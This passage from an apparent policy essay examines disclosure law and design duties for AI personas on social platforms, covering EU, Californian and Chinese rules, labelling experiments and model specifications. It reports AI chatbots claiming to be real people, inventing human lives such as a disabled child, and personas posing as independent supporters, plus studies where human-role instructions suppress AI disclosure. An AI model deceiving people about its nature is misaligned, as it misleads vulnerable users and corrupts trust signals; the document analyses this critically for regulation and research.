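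The interaction also has to be direct, which leaves out most people in a comment thread. Someone who only sees AI output isn't interacting with the system. If a persona answers one person's question and 500 others read the answer, only the person who asked has clearly interacted with the AI. The duty to inform people about interactive AI doesn't seem to cover the other 500, although they may believe the answer just as readily.

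The duty also doesn't cover messages that a person properly reviews and sends as the main correspondent, typically a customer service worker who uses AI to draft replies. But a company can't avoid disclosure just because its staff could have stepped in. A service that mixes human and AI replies has to disclose which ones came from AI. Meta's notice that its characters' posts "may be generated by both humans and AI tools" would not do that.

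### When the AI is obvious

Providers needn't disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where "almost no doubt" remains. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies. So does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, if the game makes clear that no other human can take part.

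The exception rarely applies on a social network. A provider can't rely on it if the general public can reach the system, because the audience then includes children, elderly people and others who may not recognise AI. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one when they meet it.

Even Alvin, the alien among Meta's 2023 characters, would probably need an AI notice today. It has to be obvious that the words come from an AI, and an obviously fictional character doesn't establish that. A person could be writing Alvin's lines, much as people wrote some of the most alarming "AI" posts on Moltbook.

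### What a notice has to do

A notice must be easy to notice and to understand, and it must reach people no later than their first interaction. The guidelines reject several cheaper methods when a company uses them alone:

- a sentence in the terms of service or the documentation
- a hidden watermark that only software can read
- a vague word such as "assistant", which can also describe a human
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
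- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

The little-noticed Virtual Cupid logo would fail the first of these, because only a terms page explained it. The third matters for Threads, where Meta's account is named after its assistant. The "AI" in that name helps, but an account called "Your Assistant" would need something more explicit.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. Reminders will probably be needed where people may forget or where mistakes could do serious harm, as in conversations with children or elderly people, health and financial advice, and relationships with AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the person seems confused about this.

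The Big sis Billie case shows why a single notice can fail. Under the Commission's reading of the rules, Thongbue Wongbandue's age, confusion and growing attachment would each be a reason to remind him that he was talking to an AI, and the chatbot would have to answer his questions truthfully. His case predates the rules, so it shows only what they are meant to prevent.

Under the guidelines, AI agents should disclose not only that they are artificial but also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If this applies to a persona that acts on its own across a network, its label would have to name the company behind it. A label such as "AI, run by this app" would show users that ten accounts have the same owner, which they couldn't tell from "AI" alone. Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI, so the guidelines' broader reading is among those most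 open to challenge.

### Pictures of people who don't exist

The European Commission's guidelines expressly include realistic AI-generated "personas" in the Act's definition of a deep fake. It is enough that the person could plausibly exist. The definition refers to content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission rejects a literal reading of "existing", which might exclude a portrait of an invented mother.

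A realistic AI photograph of a persona's family is therefore a deep fake, even if the company never meant to deceive anyone. The label must be visible without special software or extra clicks, and it must reach everyone who sees the photograph, so a notice on the profile page isn't enough for someone who sees it in a feed. Meta would have to label the video on Liv's account of two children walking into school if AI made it and Meta published it in the EU today. Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 don't need labels.

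Article 50 allows a lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, so that a label doesn't spoil a film. A company might claim this treatment for its AI characters, but their fictional nature has to be evident to the audience, and the Commission excludes anything ambiguous. A serial drama with a title and a cast list could qualify, but an invented parent's snapshot in a feed full of real parents' snapshots probably could not. Works that qualify must still disclose the AI in some suitable way.

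### Text that needs no visible label

The rule for text is much weaker. A deployer has to label AI-written text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. A persona's post about a town council's bypass plan would probably need a label, but a post about baking with the grandchildren would not, nor would a remark too short to convey any knowledge or opinion.

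The duty also disappears if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include checking the facts, and a quick look at the spelling isn't enough. This exception suits newspapers, where readers mainly care whether an article is accurate and who answers for it. It suits personas badly. An employee could confirm every statement about a vaccine in a post by an invented mother of two, and the post could then appear without a visible AI label under this rule. The medical facts would be right, but no mother would have made the decision that the post describes. (A reviewer who took fact-checking seriously would presumably object to the children.)

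For readers who don't reply, the largest gap in Article 50 is thus plain text about an invented life. The provider must add hidden marks to longer text, but these only help readers who suspect the post and run a detection tool. Consumer law may fill part of the gap if the persona amounts to a trader posing as a consumer.

### One persona, four acts

Suppose a photo app invents Rosa, a retired gardener with two grandchildren and an allotment. The app's own model produces her words and pictures, and no employee checks them. Tom, a real user in Lyon, sees Rosa's photo of the grandchildren holding a marrow and asks what variety it is. Rosa replies with a paragraph of advice, likes Tom's latest post and later sends him a private message asking how his beans are doing.

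| What Rosa does | What the app must disclose | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the family photograph | A visible label for everyone who sees it, and a hidden mark in the file | Possibly the caption, because very short text needs no mark |
| Answers Tom's comment | Tom must learn, by then at the latest, that Rosa is AI. The paragraph needs a hidden mark | Other readers need no visible notice, unless the advice concerns a matter of public interest |
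| Likes Tom's post | Possibly a notice to Tom | No mark or label is needed, and people who see the total learn nothing |
| Sends a private message | A clear notice at the start, a truthful answer if Tom asks, and reminders if he becomes attached | Little, if the app follows the guidelines |

The like is the hardest to classify. The Commission's definition of interaction includes actions as well as words, and covers AI actions that prompt a human response. A like that sends Tom a notification and leads him to look at Rosa's profile might fit. But an exchange also has to be genuinely conversational or responsive, and a like is barely conversational. The duty to mark content doesn't apply to a like, because the guidelines exclude actions that contain no AI-generated content.

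The app could meet nearly all of these duties by putting a plain "AI" label beside Rosa's name wherever it appears. The label would also inform people who read Rosa's advice without replying, whom the Act largely overlooks. It would not help someone who sees only that Tom's post has 41 likes.

### California's intent requirement

California regulated bots seven years earlier and much more narrowly. Its *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in the state "with the intent to mislead" them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the operator also means to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

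Rosa could post family photographs in California with no label and not break this law, because the photographs sell nothing and concern no election. The law might apply if the app had Rosa praise a seed company's beans as the best in a made-up harvest, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the company intended.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A company whose staff wrote a fair share of a persona's posts could argue that the account wasn't a bot. *Business and Professions Code § 17942* (2018) adds that the law imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms". That wording most naturally protects companies that host other people's bots, but a platform accused over its own persona would surely cite it.

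The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these obstacles. It required bots to disclose themselves on first contact, answer truthfully when asked and never try to pass as human. It did not mention sales, votes or intent, and each violation would have carried a $1,000 penalty. The version that reached the state Senate covered any automated account that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which would include an unlabelled persona. A committee held the bill in August 2025. A year later, the official summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) still described the older law as existing law.

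### Companion chatbots in the United States

Lawmakers have had more success with chatbots that people befriend. New York passed a law on AI companions in 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's October 2025 law as the first with specific protections for young people. That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake such a chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly notify users that it isn't one. The law doesn't require proof of intent, and an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

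Rosa's private messages to Tom would probably bring the app within this law if he lived in California. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so the app couldn't escape the law by arguing that Rosa mostly posts public comments. But the law requires notice to people who interact with the chatbot, which again leaves out those who only read.

The 2025 law requires a reminder at least every three hours when the operator knows that the user is a minor. A law approved in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces this requirement with a longer list of duties from July 2027. Operators will have to remind children periodically that they are dealing with AI and take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. The old requirement appears to lapse in January 2027, which would leave a six-month gap.

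California has no matching rule for adults except in customer service, where a law signed in September 2026 prohibits businesses with revenue above $500 million from presenting a chatbot as human. A companion chatbot that told a 76-year-old man it was real might still violate the duty to notify, but California law doesn't expressly forbid the claim.

Two other California measures concern pictures. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's bills, reports that advertisements must disclose when they prominently feature an AI-generated performer who looks like a real human. The state also revised its AI Transparency Act to focus on disclosures embedded in AI-generated content instead of visible ones. California is therefore moving away from visible labels like the one the EU requires on Rosa's family photograph, except in advertisements that feature her.

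### China's rules

China's measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, reports that five government agencies issued them in response to emotional dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable users. According to Just Security, providers must tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI, and remind anyone who continues for two hours to take a break. Providers also can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

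It's less clear whether these rules cover a bot like Comment Robert. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, says they target services that provide sustained, human-like emotional interaction. One cheeky comment under a photograph isn't sustained interaction, but trading insults with someone for fifty replies might be. Separate, older Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated content rather than the relationship between the AI and the user. They require visible labels on much of that content, as well as hidden labels in the file data.

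The table compares how these laws would treat Rosa with no label at all.

| Law | What triggers disclosure | Rosa's public post about the grandchildren | Rosa's private chat with Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Direct interaction, realistic AI images, some public-interest text | Photograph covered, plain text usually not | Covered |
| California, 2019 | Intent to deceive in order to sell something or sway a vote | Not covered | Only if Rosa is selling or campaigning |
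| California, 2025 | A companion chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a human | Probably not covered for people who only read | Probably covered |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Sustained, human-like emotional interaction | Probably not covered | Probably covered if it continues |

All the recent laws protect people taking part in a conversation better than people reading it. That makes sense if the main danger is emotional dependence, but less so for trust signals, which most people encounter as readers.

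### How many people notice

The experiments with labels suggest that people in a conversation are also easier to inform. In the study of chatbot labels, recall was 97.8%. If people who missed the label guessed at the same rate as those who never saw one (29.5%), then (97.8 − 29.5)/(100 − 29.5), or about 97%, really noticed it. That is a very good result for the kind of notice Tom would get before a private chat.

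The eye-tracking study of news readers tested conditions closer to those of a social feed. But it had only 40 participants, so the true share of similar readers who overlook a disclosure at least once could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. Neither study followed people through weeks of scrolling a feed, so the share who would notice Rosa's label is unknown.

Readers could be more likely to notice a persona's label than a label on a single viral picture, because the persona's label appears repeatedly. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of noticing the label on each of Rosa's posts. If the chances are independent, about 3% of readers would miss it on all five of the first five posts. They probably aren't independent, because people learn to ignore marks they see constantly. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and warns against disclosures so frequent that users stop seeing them. Readers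 who notice the label on one post also have to remember its meaning when they see later posts.

### Whether a label weakens the message

People who notice a label may still find the message persuasive, as the experiments with openly artificial debaters and groups of agents showed. Whether this means the label has failed depends on whether the message offers an argument or a personal experience. If Rosa argues that a May frost is common in Lyon and cites the weather records, the argument is as good from a machine as from a gardener, so readers who found it less persuasive because of the label would be ignoring sound reasons. If Rosa writes "I lost my beans to frost last May", the label should remove nearly all of the post's value as testimony, because the experience is invented, and a drop in belief would mean that the label was working.

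The German Instagram experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan comes closer to testing the second kind. Its labels reduced belief slightly, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 39th. The effect may be small partly because an altered picture can still show a real event, so readers were right not to reject every labelled image. A drop this small would not be enough for a persona's photograph of a family that does not exist.

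A better experiment would present the same claim as an argument to some people and as a personal experience to others, with and without a label. A useful label would make the personal experience much less persuasive without changing how persuasive the argument is. The persuasion research described here has focused on arguments, partly because they are easier to compare.

### Whether honest users pay for it

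A label lowers trust in the account that carries it, which is useful when the account is an AI persona but a drawback when it belongs to a real person. In the experiments with Airbnb hosts and freelancers, even suspected AI use could reduce trust in a person. Putting a single word such as "AI" on every affected account would place Rosa, an AI persona, in the same category as a real gardener who used a model to correct their grammar.

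European law avoids part of this problem. Text that AI has only translated or corrected for grammar doesn't need a hidden mark, and private individuals don't have to label what they post for personal reasons. People who earn a regular income from an account do have a duty to label, but only for deep fakes and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest. These limits seem well judged, because readers gain much more from learning that an account has no person behind it than from learning that a person used a spelling tool. A clear label would distinguish the two.

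Leaving AI unlabelled also harms honest people. Freelancer.com didn't label the letters its tool wrote, and employers there seemed to give less weight to other applicants' letters too. A label limits this distrust to the accounts that carry it, as long as people believe that every AI account is labelled.

### What happens to posts without a label

Labelling is usually incomplete, and two experiments mentioned earlier found that labelling some AI content makes the rest seem more authentic. The German study shows that this reaction can be partly reasonable. Half of its twelve posts were genuine, but once three of the AI posts were labelled, six of the nine unlabelled posts (67%) were genuine. A reader was therefore right to trust the unlabelled posts somewhat more, but the three AI posts among them gained the same extra trust.

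Belief in unlabelled images rose by only about a fifth as much as belief in labelled images fell, but the rise applies to more posts. If the effects stayed the same size in a feed where one post in twenty had a label, the combined rise for the other 19 would be nearly four times the fall for the labelled one. The rise would probably shrink as labels became rarer, and the experiment can't show by how much. Whether readers ended up better informed would depend on how many of the 19 unlabelled posts were synthetic.

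Under Article 50, many AI-made posts will still have no label. Private people may share AI-made pictures on social media without labelling them, an AI-written post about family life needs no visible label, and covert operators will ignore the rules. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that a post has a human author, and users who learn to treat it as proof will be misled. A platform can reasonably promise that it has labelled all of its own personas, but it should be careful not to imply more.

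### Which cues a label can protect

Labels protect signs of sincerity better than signs of popularity or consensus, because readers see the label beside the story they are judging. If Rosa's label says plainly that no such gardener exists, a reader who notices and understands it no longer has a reason to treat the frost story as testimony. The label can't show whether Rosa's advice is sound, but readers can check advice in other ways. The evidence that labels work this way is stronger for private conversations, where nearly everyone notices them, than for feeds.

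An "AI" label is less useful for judging consensus. Readers who notice every label can leave the personas out when they estimate how many people agree. But they may still feel outnumbered, as participants did when several AI agents opposed them, and the label doesn't show when ten personas have the same operator. A label that names the operator would show this, so the Commission's advice on agents could matter more for apparent consensus than the basic duty to disclose.

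Disclosure rules give almost no protection to measures of popularity such as like counts, because labels on accounts don't appear in the totals. Neither Article 50 nor the American and Chinese laws described here clearly require anyone to tell readers what a like count includes, so protecting these counts takes a rule about what platforms may count.

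## Design obligations for platforms and persona-running models

Whoever builds and instructs the AI model is responsible for what a persona says, and the platform is responsible for where the persona appears and how its activity counts. Both sets of duties are needed because the platform controls the like count, but the persona's words come from a model that a different company may have built. A rule about what a like count may include would not stop a persona from telling someone that it is human.

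A company that runs both the platform and the model behind its personas owes both sets of duties, and neither set can replace the other. Suppose Rosa, the photo app's invented gardener, praises a bypass in a comment and claims to have lived in the town for 30 years. The model writing her comment can't detect that 40 other personas are praising the bypass elsewhere, and the software that ranks the comment can't detect her claim about living there.

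| Duty | Who owes it | Cue it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Model | Sincerity |
| Do not claim human experience as fact | Model | Sincerity |
| Do not pose as an independent supporter | Model | Consensus |
| Keep human and synthetic totals apart | Platform | Popularity |
| Leave personas out of votes and trends | Platform | Popularity and consensus |
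| Keep the label on posts that people share | Platform | Sincerity |
| Limit unprompted contact | Platform | Sincerity of a stranger's interest |
| Publish a register of personas | Platform | Consensus |
| Let outsiders audit all of this | Platform | All three |

### What developers have promised

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, says that the assistant "should not pretend to be human or have feelings", although it may answer pleasantries naturally (OpenAI, 2025). If someone who feels sad asks how it is doing, the assistant may say "I'm chugging along as always" but may not claim to feel down too.

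OpenAI ranks these rules by who can override them. Root-level rules hold in every conversation, but a developer (a company that builds a product on the model) can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction. The rule against pretending to be human is user-level, while the rule against "proactive flirtation" is root-level. A platform could therefore apparently instruct a persona to claim to be human, but not to flirt with someone uninvited. For an account in a public feed, the rule against pretending to be human seems like the one that should be harder to override. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, so the platform would risk action against its OpenAI account.

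OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mostly concern teenagers and how models describe their own limits, and mention no change to the rule on pretending to be human.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), sets a stricter rule. As the blogger thezvi quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This holds even when Claude is playing another AI character, so a company can give Claude a new name and manner but can't have it deny being an AI.

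Meta's published rules mainly cover other people. Outside developers can download its Llama models, but the acceptable use policy forbids them to present the output as human-generated or to produce fake engagement. Meta's Community Standards ban users from running fake accounts. Neither set of rules clearly applies to Meta's own characters, and the internal standards that Reuters saw allowed Meta's chatbots to claim to be real people.

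Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It focused on whether each company's models followed that company's own guidelines, and found significant and consistent discrepancies. The test covered the guidelines in general, not personas in particular. OpenAI has since published its own tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

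### Admitting to being an AI

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure By Design* that a model should say it is an AI whenever someone asks it directly. This works even when the company deploying the model omits an on-screen label or can't show one, as on a phone call. It also doesn't interrupt people who are happy to play along with the persona and haven't asked.

The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran about 7,000 tests in text and 42,000 in voice. In the baseline tests, the model's instructions described it as a helpful assistant. In others, the instructions gave it a human role, such as "You are a female called Jane", or told it never to say it was an AI. The rate at which models disclosed that they were AIs was often high at baseline, fell substantially in the human roles and could drop almost to zero when the instructions forbade disclosure.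 It also varied between developers and between text and voice.

The result for human roles matters most for platform-run personas, because their instructions would probably look like Jane's: they would give a name and a manner but might not mention honesty. A company could end up with a persona that denies being an AI even though no one there asked for that.

On a large network, even a high rate of disclosure leaves many people misled. If 10,000 people a day ask a persona whether it is human and it answers truthfully 99% of the time, 100 people a day get a false answer. Gausen and colleagues therefore suggest both training models to disclose that they are AI and adding classifiers, programs that detect questions about identity and step in.

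They separate questions about identity from questions about a role. An AI must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but its character may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" because an AI can play those parts. In ordinary speech, the two kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. Wongbandue asked Big sis Billie whether she was real, which a model might take as a question about the character's affection. A safe rule would treat "real" as meaning "human" unless the user has clearly said otherwise.

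### A question inside a game

Suppose that Tom knows Rosa is an AI and proposes a murder mystery by private message, with himself as the detective and Rosa as the chief suspect in a poisoning at a flower show. He writes that nobody human could have carried the prize marrow alone, and demands to know what Rosa is. Rosa can answer in character that years of digging make a person strong. Tom set up the game, his question is part of the plot, and he won't act on the answer outside the game.

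Twenty messages later Tom writes, "Wait, are you actually a real person? I'm free on Saturday and could bring you some seedlings." He has dropped the detective's voice, and his own plans for Saturday depend on the answer. Rosa should say plainly that it is an AI run by the app, that it has no allotment and that it can't meet him. It can then offer to go back to the flower show.

The hard case is when Tom simply asks "are you real?" in the middle of the game. A developer can decide what the model should do by comparing the expected harm from the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that Tom is sincere. Suppose that breaking character needlessly does him 1 unit of harm, by annoying him, and that misleading him when he wants to know does 50. The expected harm is then 50p if the model stays in character and 1 − p if it breaks character, so breaking character is better whenever p is above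 1/51, or about 2%. The 50 is a guess, but even if it were 10, the threshold would be only 9%. A short aside in brackets would also annoy Tom less than stopping the game entirely.

Anthropic's wording requires a model to judge whether someone is sincerely asking if it is human, and the model can get this wrong. The rule that Gausen and colleagues propose avoids that judgment but would interrupt a vampire story whenever a villager asked the stranger if he was human. The sincerity test suits a private game the user set up, but the stricter rule is better in a public thread, because other readers never agreed to play and may believe the answer.

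### Claiming a life

Meta's assistant told a New York parents' group that it had a gifted, disabled child. Nobody had asked whether it was an AI, so a rule requiring models to answer that question truthfully would not have prevented the comment. Preventing it would have required a second rule, that a model should not present as fact an experience only a person could have had.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025), who works at Google, tested something similar on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Diep gave each model one of four human careers or a neutral instruction, then asked four questions about its expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" The table shows how often the models acknowledged being AI.

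| Role in the instructions | Answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models in the neurosurgeon's role described medical school and surgical training they never had. The questions never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI, and answers that didn't mention the subject counted as non-disclosure, so the low figures don't measure how often models denied being an AI. Diep tried only one wording for each career, so the gap between the advisor and the surgeon may come from the phrasing. A second AI model classified the answers, and its labels matched Diep's on 168 of 177.

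In a further experiment, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the surgeon's role raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently disclose but often didn't while playing a human role. A platform could easily add a sentence like the first to every persona's instructions, though a third of the answers in the experiment still didn't disclose. Diep also found that models of similar size differed a great deal, so a platform would have to test its own model with the instructions it means to use.

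A persona that follows this second rule can still be useful. Instead of writing "I lost my beans to frost last May", Rosa could write that several gardeners on the app lost their beans to frost, and link to their posts. That passes on real testimony and lets readers check it. The rule would need an exception for fiction that everyone present recognises as fiction.

A rule against AI personas claiming human experience is easier to break by implying such experience than by stating it. "Nothing beats the smell of tomato leaves in June" claims no experience, yet most readers would assume the writer had smelled them. The model also can't follow the rule if the company has written "grandmother of two" into the profile, so the duty has to cover the people who write a persona's instructions as well as those who train the model.

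### Posing as a supporter

OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that the assistant must never steer users towards "an agenda of its own", but it allows developers to supply one. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

In a private chat, such an instruction produces one slanted voice. If a platform gave the same instruction to 100 personas, the result would be a crowd that may provide no more information than two independent people. A model can't prevent this by itself because it has access only to its own conversation. But it can refuse to claim membership of the group whose opinion is in question, so Rosa would never write "as a local, I'm for the bypass". It can also state the case for the bypass without claiming to hold the view, and say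 who runs the account when it recommends a product.

A social network could also promise never to use hidden instructions to compromise its personas' objectivity on purpose. OpenAI makes this promise for its own products, such as ChatGPT, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, an article published in March 2026. Outsiders would need to see the social network's instructions to know whether it had kept its promise.

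### Keeping personas out of the numbers

If a platform counts its personas' likes separately and labels the rest "people", the label will be wrong, because some of those likes will come from third-party bots it hasn't caught. The label "5,000 likes, not counting our AI accounts" is clumsier but accurate. A separate total for AI accounts could itself become a popularity cue, so the simplest option is not to show one.

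Long and Huang propose "authenticity disclosure", in which sites show how visible activity came about without ruling on whether any account is a bot. On Pump.fun, the token site they studied, a listing shows the creator's identifier but not whether that creator has already launched hundreds of tokens, or whether the early purchases came from related wallets. A social network could similarly report that most of a post's first likes came from accounts less than a week old. Such facts are easier to establish than whether an account is a bot. But readers may not know how to interpret this information, and an operator can let accounts age before using them.

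A platform excludes personas from votes and trends by giving their activity zero weight in polls, comment rankings and lists of popular topics. Schroeder and colleagues would also discount synthetic engagement when platforms share advertising revenue, so that nobody earns money from it.

Replies are the main loophole. If a persona's comment provokes a 40-comment argument between two people, removing the persona's comment leaves the other 40, which may push the post up the feed. The platform could count people instead of comments, which would reduce the 40 to 2. That would undervalue a long, good conversation between two friends, so the platform might do this only in threads where a persona has taken part.

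### Labels that survive a screenshot

A digital mark can be signed data about a file's origin, stored in the file, or a watermark hidden in an image or recording. A screenshot doesn't keep the signed data, and Gausen and colleagues note that audio watermarks have to survive compression and changes of format. People who receive a copy also need a tool to read any mark that remains.

The most durable place for a visible AI label is the display name, as in "Rosa (AI)", because anyone sharing a screenshot of what Rosa said will usually include her name. Liv's label was on the profile, so a screenshot of one post didn't include it. Someone can crop out the display name, but the screenshot is then weaker evidence that a gardener wrote the post, because it doesn't name the speaker.

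An AI account's label is lost when someone copies the text of its posts. A label in the name also teaches people to look there, which helps unlabeled bots pass as human. Platforms should at least stop ordinary accounts from imitating the official label, or pranksters will soon pose as the company's AI.

### Contact by invitation

People tend to assume that a stranger who messages them first is interested in them, and several companies the FTC pursued made money from that assumption. A platform can keep that assumption reliable by letting personas reply to people who tag or message them but not start conversations. Blocking a persona should also stop all contact from it, and limiting each thread to one persona would prevent artificial majorities.

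This would sacrifice a real benefit, since Comment Robert's uninvited comments made threads on Weibo livelier. A network could keep some of that benefit by asking users once whether they want an AI account to reply when nobody else has. The obvious way to defeat the rule is to turn the option on by default and make it hard to find, and Weibo's users already had trouble finding a setting of that kind. The platform should leave the option off for users who don't answer.

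### A register and someone to check it

A public register would list every persona a platform runs, with its account name, its operator, the dates it was active and a summary of its instructions. It would also cover deleted personas and archive their posts, since Meta's deletions in January 2025 removed much of the evidence about its characters. Researchers could then find personas without having to guess their names, and could see when many accounts that agree with each other have the same operator.

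Few people scrolling through a feed would open the register, so it can't replace labels. Its value depends on whether it is complete, and a company that wants to hide a persona will leave that persona out.

To find personas missing from the register, auditors would do better to start with the servers that run the company's models than with a random sample of accounts. Records there should show which accounts received the output, and the auditors could compare those accounts with the register. If 1% of a network's busy accounts were undeclared personas, a random sample of 300 busy accounts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share were 0.01%, the chance would fall to 3%, although a network with 10 million busy accounts would still have 1,000 undeclared personas.

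Platforms should also test how each persona answers identity questions under its real instructions, since Diep's results show that testing the assistant without a persona would reveal very little.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit each year, so this would extend an existing practice. A familiar weakness of such audits is that the company pays the auditor and controls the records. Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers protected access to data and supplementing it with journalism and whistleblower reports. They doubt that voluntary measures would be enough, because inauthentic accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. One of their remedies is for app stores and advertising markets to drop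 platforms that don't comply.

### Proving that someone is a person

Leaving a platform's own personas out of its counts does not exclude bots that other people run. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The applicant stores the credential on a phone. When they join a site, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, with a code unique to that credential and site. If they try to open a second account there, the site receives the same code. Two sites can't match their codes to follow one person, and the issuer can't see where anyone uses the credential.

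Credentials are useful against platform-run personas because someone other than the platform issues them. A company can invent a thousand personas but can't give them credentials, so even the company would find it hard to inflate a total of likes from credential holders. Outsiders must be able to check the proofs, however, because otherwise readers would still have to take the company's word for the total.

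A credential shows that a person holds an account, not that the person wrote its posts. The AI clones that Liu and colleagues described to social media users would pass a credential check, since each has a human owner. People can also sell or lend credentials.

The best-known working system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before. In 2025, Match Group, which owns Tinder, announced a trial of World's system in Japan. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the scans in March 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop in May 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data in May 2025. EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. Among many other uses, these wallets could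 let sites check that a user is a person.

Privacy objections concern both the data and its uses. If iris data leaks, the person can't get a new iris. Schroeder and colleagues add that real-identity rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who need anonymity to speak safely. But a credential needn't reveal a name, and they favour options for verified but anonymous posting. Such options protect users from platforms better than from credential issuers. A hostile government that issues the only accepted credential can silence a critic by refusing to renew it, even if it doesn't know what the critic has posted.

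The other objection is that requiring credentials would exclude the millions of people online who have no identity documents. Several issuers with different checks would let more of them qualify. But if five issuers don't compare records, one person can get five credentials, so wider access makes the count less exact.

Counting only likes from verified users can distort popularity too. Suppose one post has 500 likes in a town where 80% of users hold credentials, and another has 600 likes in a town where 40% do. If each post's likes come from a representative mix of its town's users, the verified totals are 400 and 240, so the less popular post appears well ahead. A site that hid unverified likes would replace one misleading number with another and encourage readers to treat everyone without a credential as a probable bot.

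It is reasonable to offer credentials to people who want them, but making them a requirement for taking part is a poor idea. Platforms don't need credentials to deal with their own personas.

### Whether to ban them

Dennett wanted to outlaw counterfeit people, whoever made them. A narrower ban would cover only the personas that platforms create and place among their own users. It would remove the conflict of interest, because the company that sets the counts and labels would have no personas of its own to favour. It would also be simpler to enforce than nine duties, several of which depend on records that only the company holds.

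Opponents of a ban can say that nobody has measured how much harm these accounts do, and that banning them would stop people from finding out. A ban would prohibit openly fictional characters along with deceptive ones, which would raise serious free speech questions in the United States. Platforms could evade it by paying a separate company to run the personas, or by steering users to build the same characters themselves. It would not affect third-party bots, so readers would still have reason to doubt strangers.

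Regulated use also has a problem, because labels and model rules work imperfectly and a company that profits from engagement has little reason to improve them. Deciding what to allow is easier if the persona's life story is considered separately from its other features. On Weibo, Comment Robert drew extra replies with almost no personal history, while Meta's characters had elaborate histories and attracted little interest. The two services differed in too many ways for this to be a proper test, but the comparison suggests that invented personal details, such as having children, add considerable risk and little benefit.

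The better rule would therefore bar platforms from placing accounts with invented but believable human lives in a shared feed, even if the accounts are labeled. It would still allow Alvin the alien and a cheerful bot that comments when invited, subject to the duties in the table. Realistic characters could appear in a separate section that people choose to enter.

A platform that finds this too strict could apply to run a time-limited trial, provided it lets outside researchers publish the results, including any effect on how much real users trust one another.

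Regulators would still have to decide which details amount to claiming a human life. It is probably harmless for a persona to have a favourite tomato, but plainly not to mention a dead husband. A workable test is whether an employee of the company would be lying if they posted the detail about themselves and it wasn't true. By that test, a persona could have a name, a sense of humour and strong opinions about gardening, but it couldn't claim to have grandchildren.
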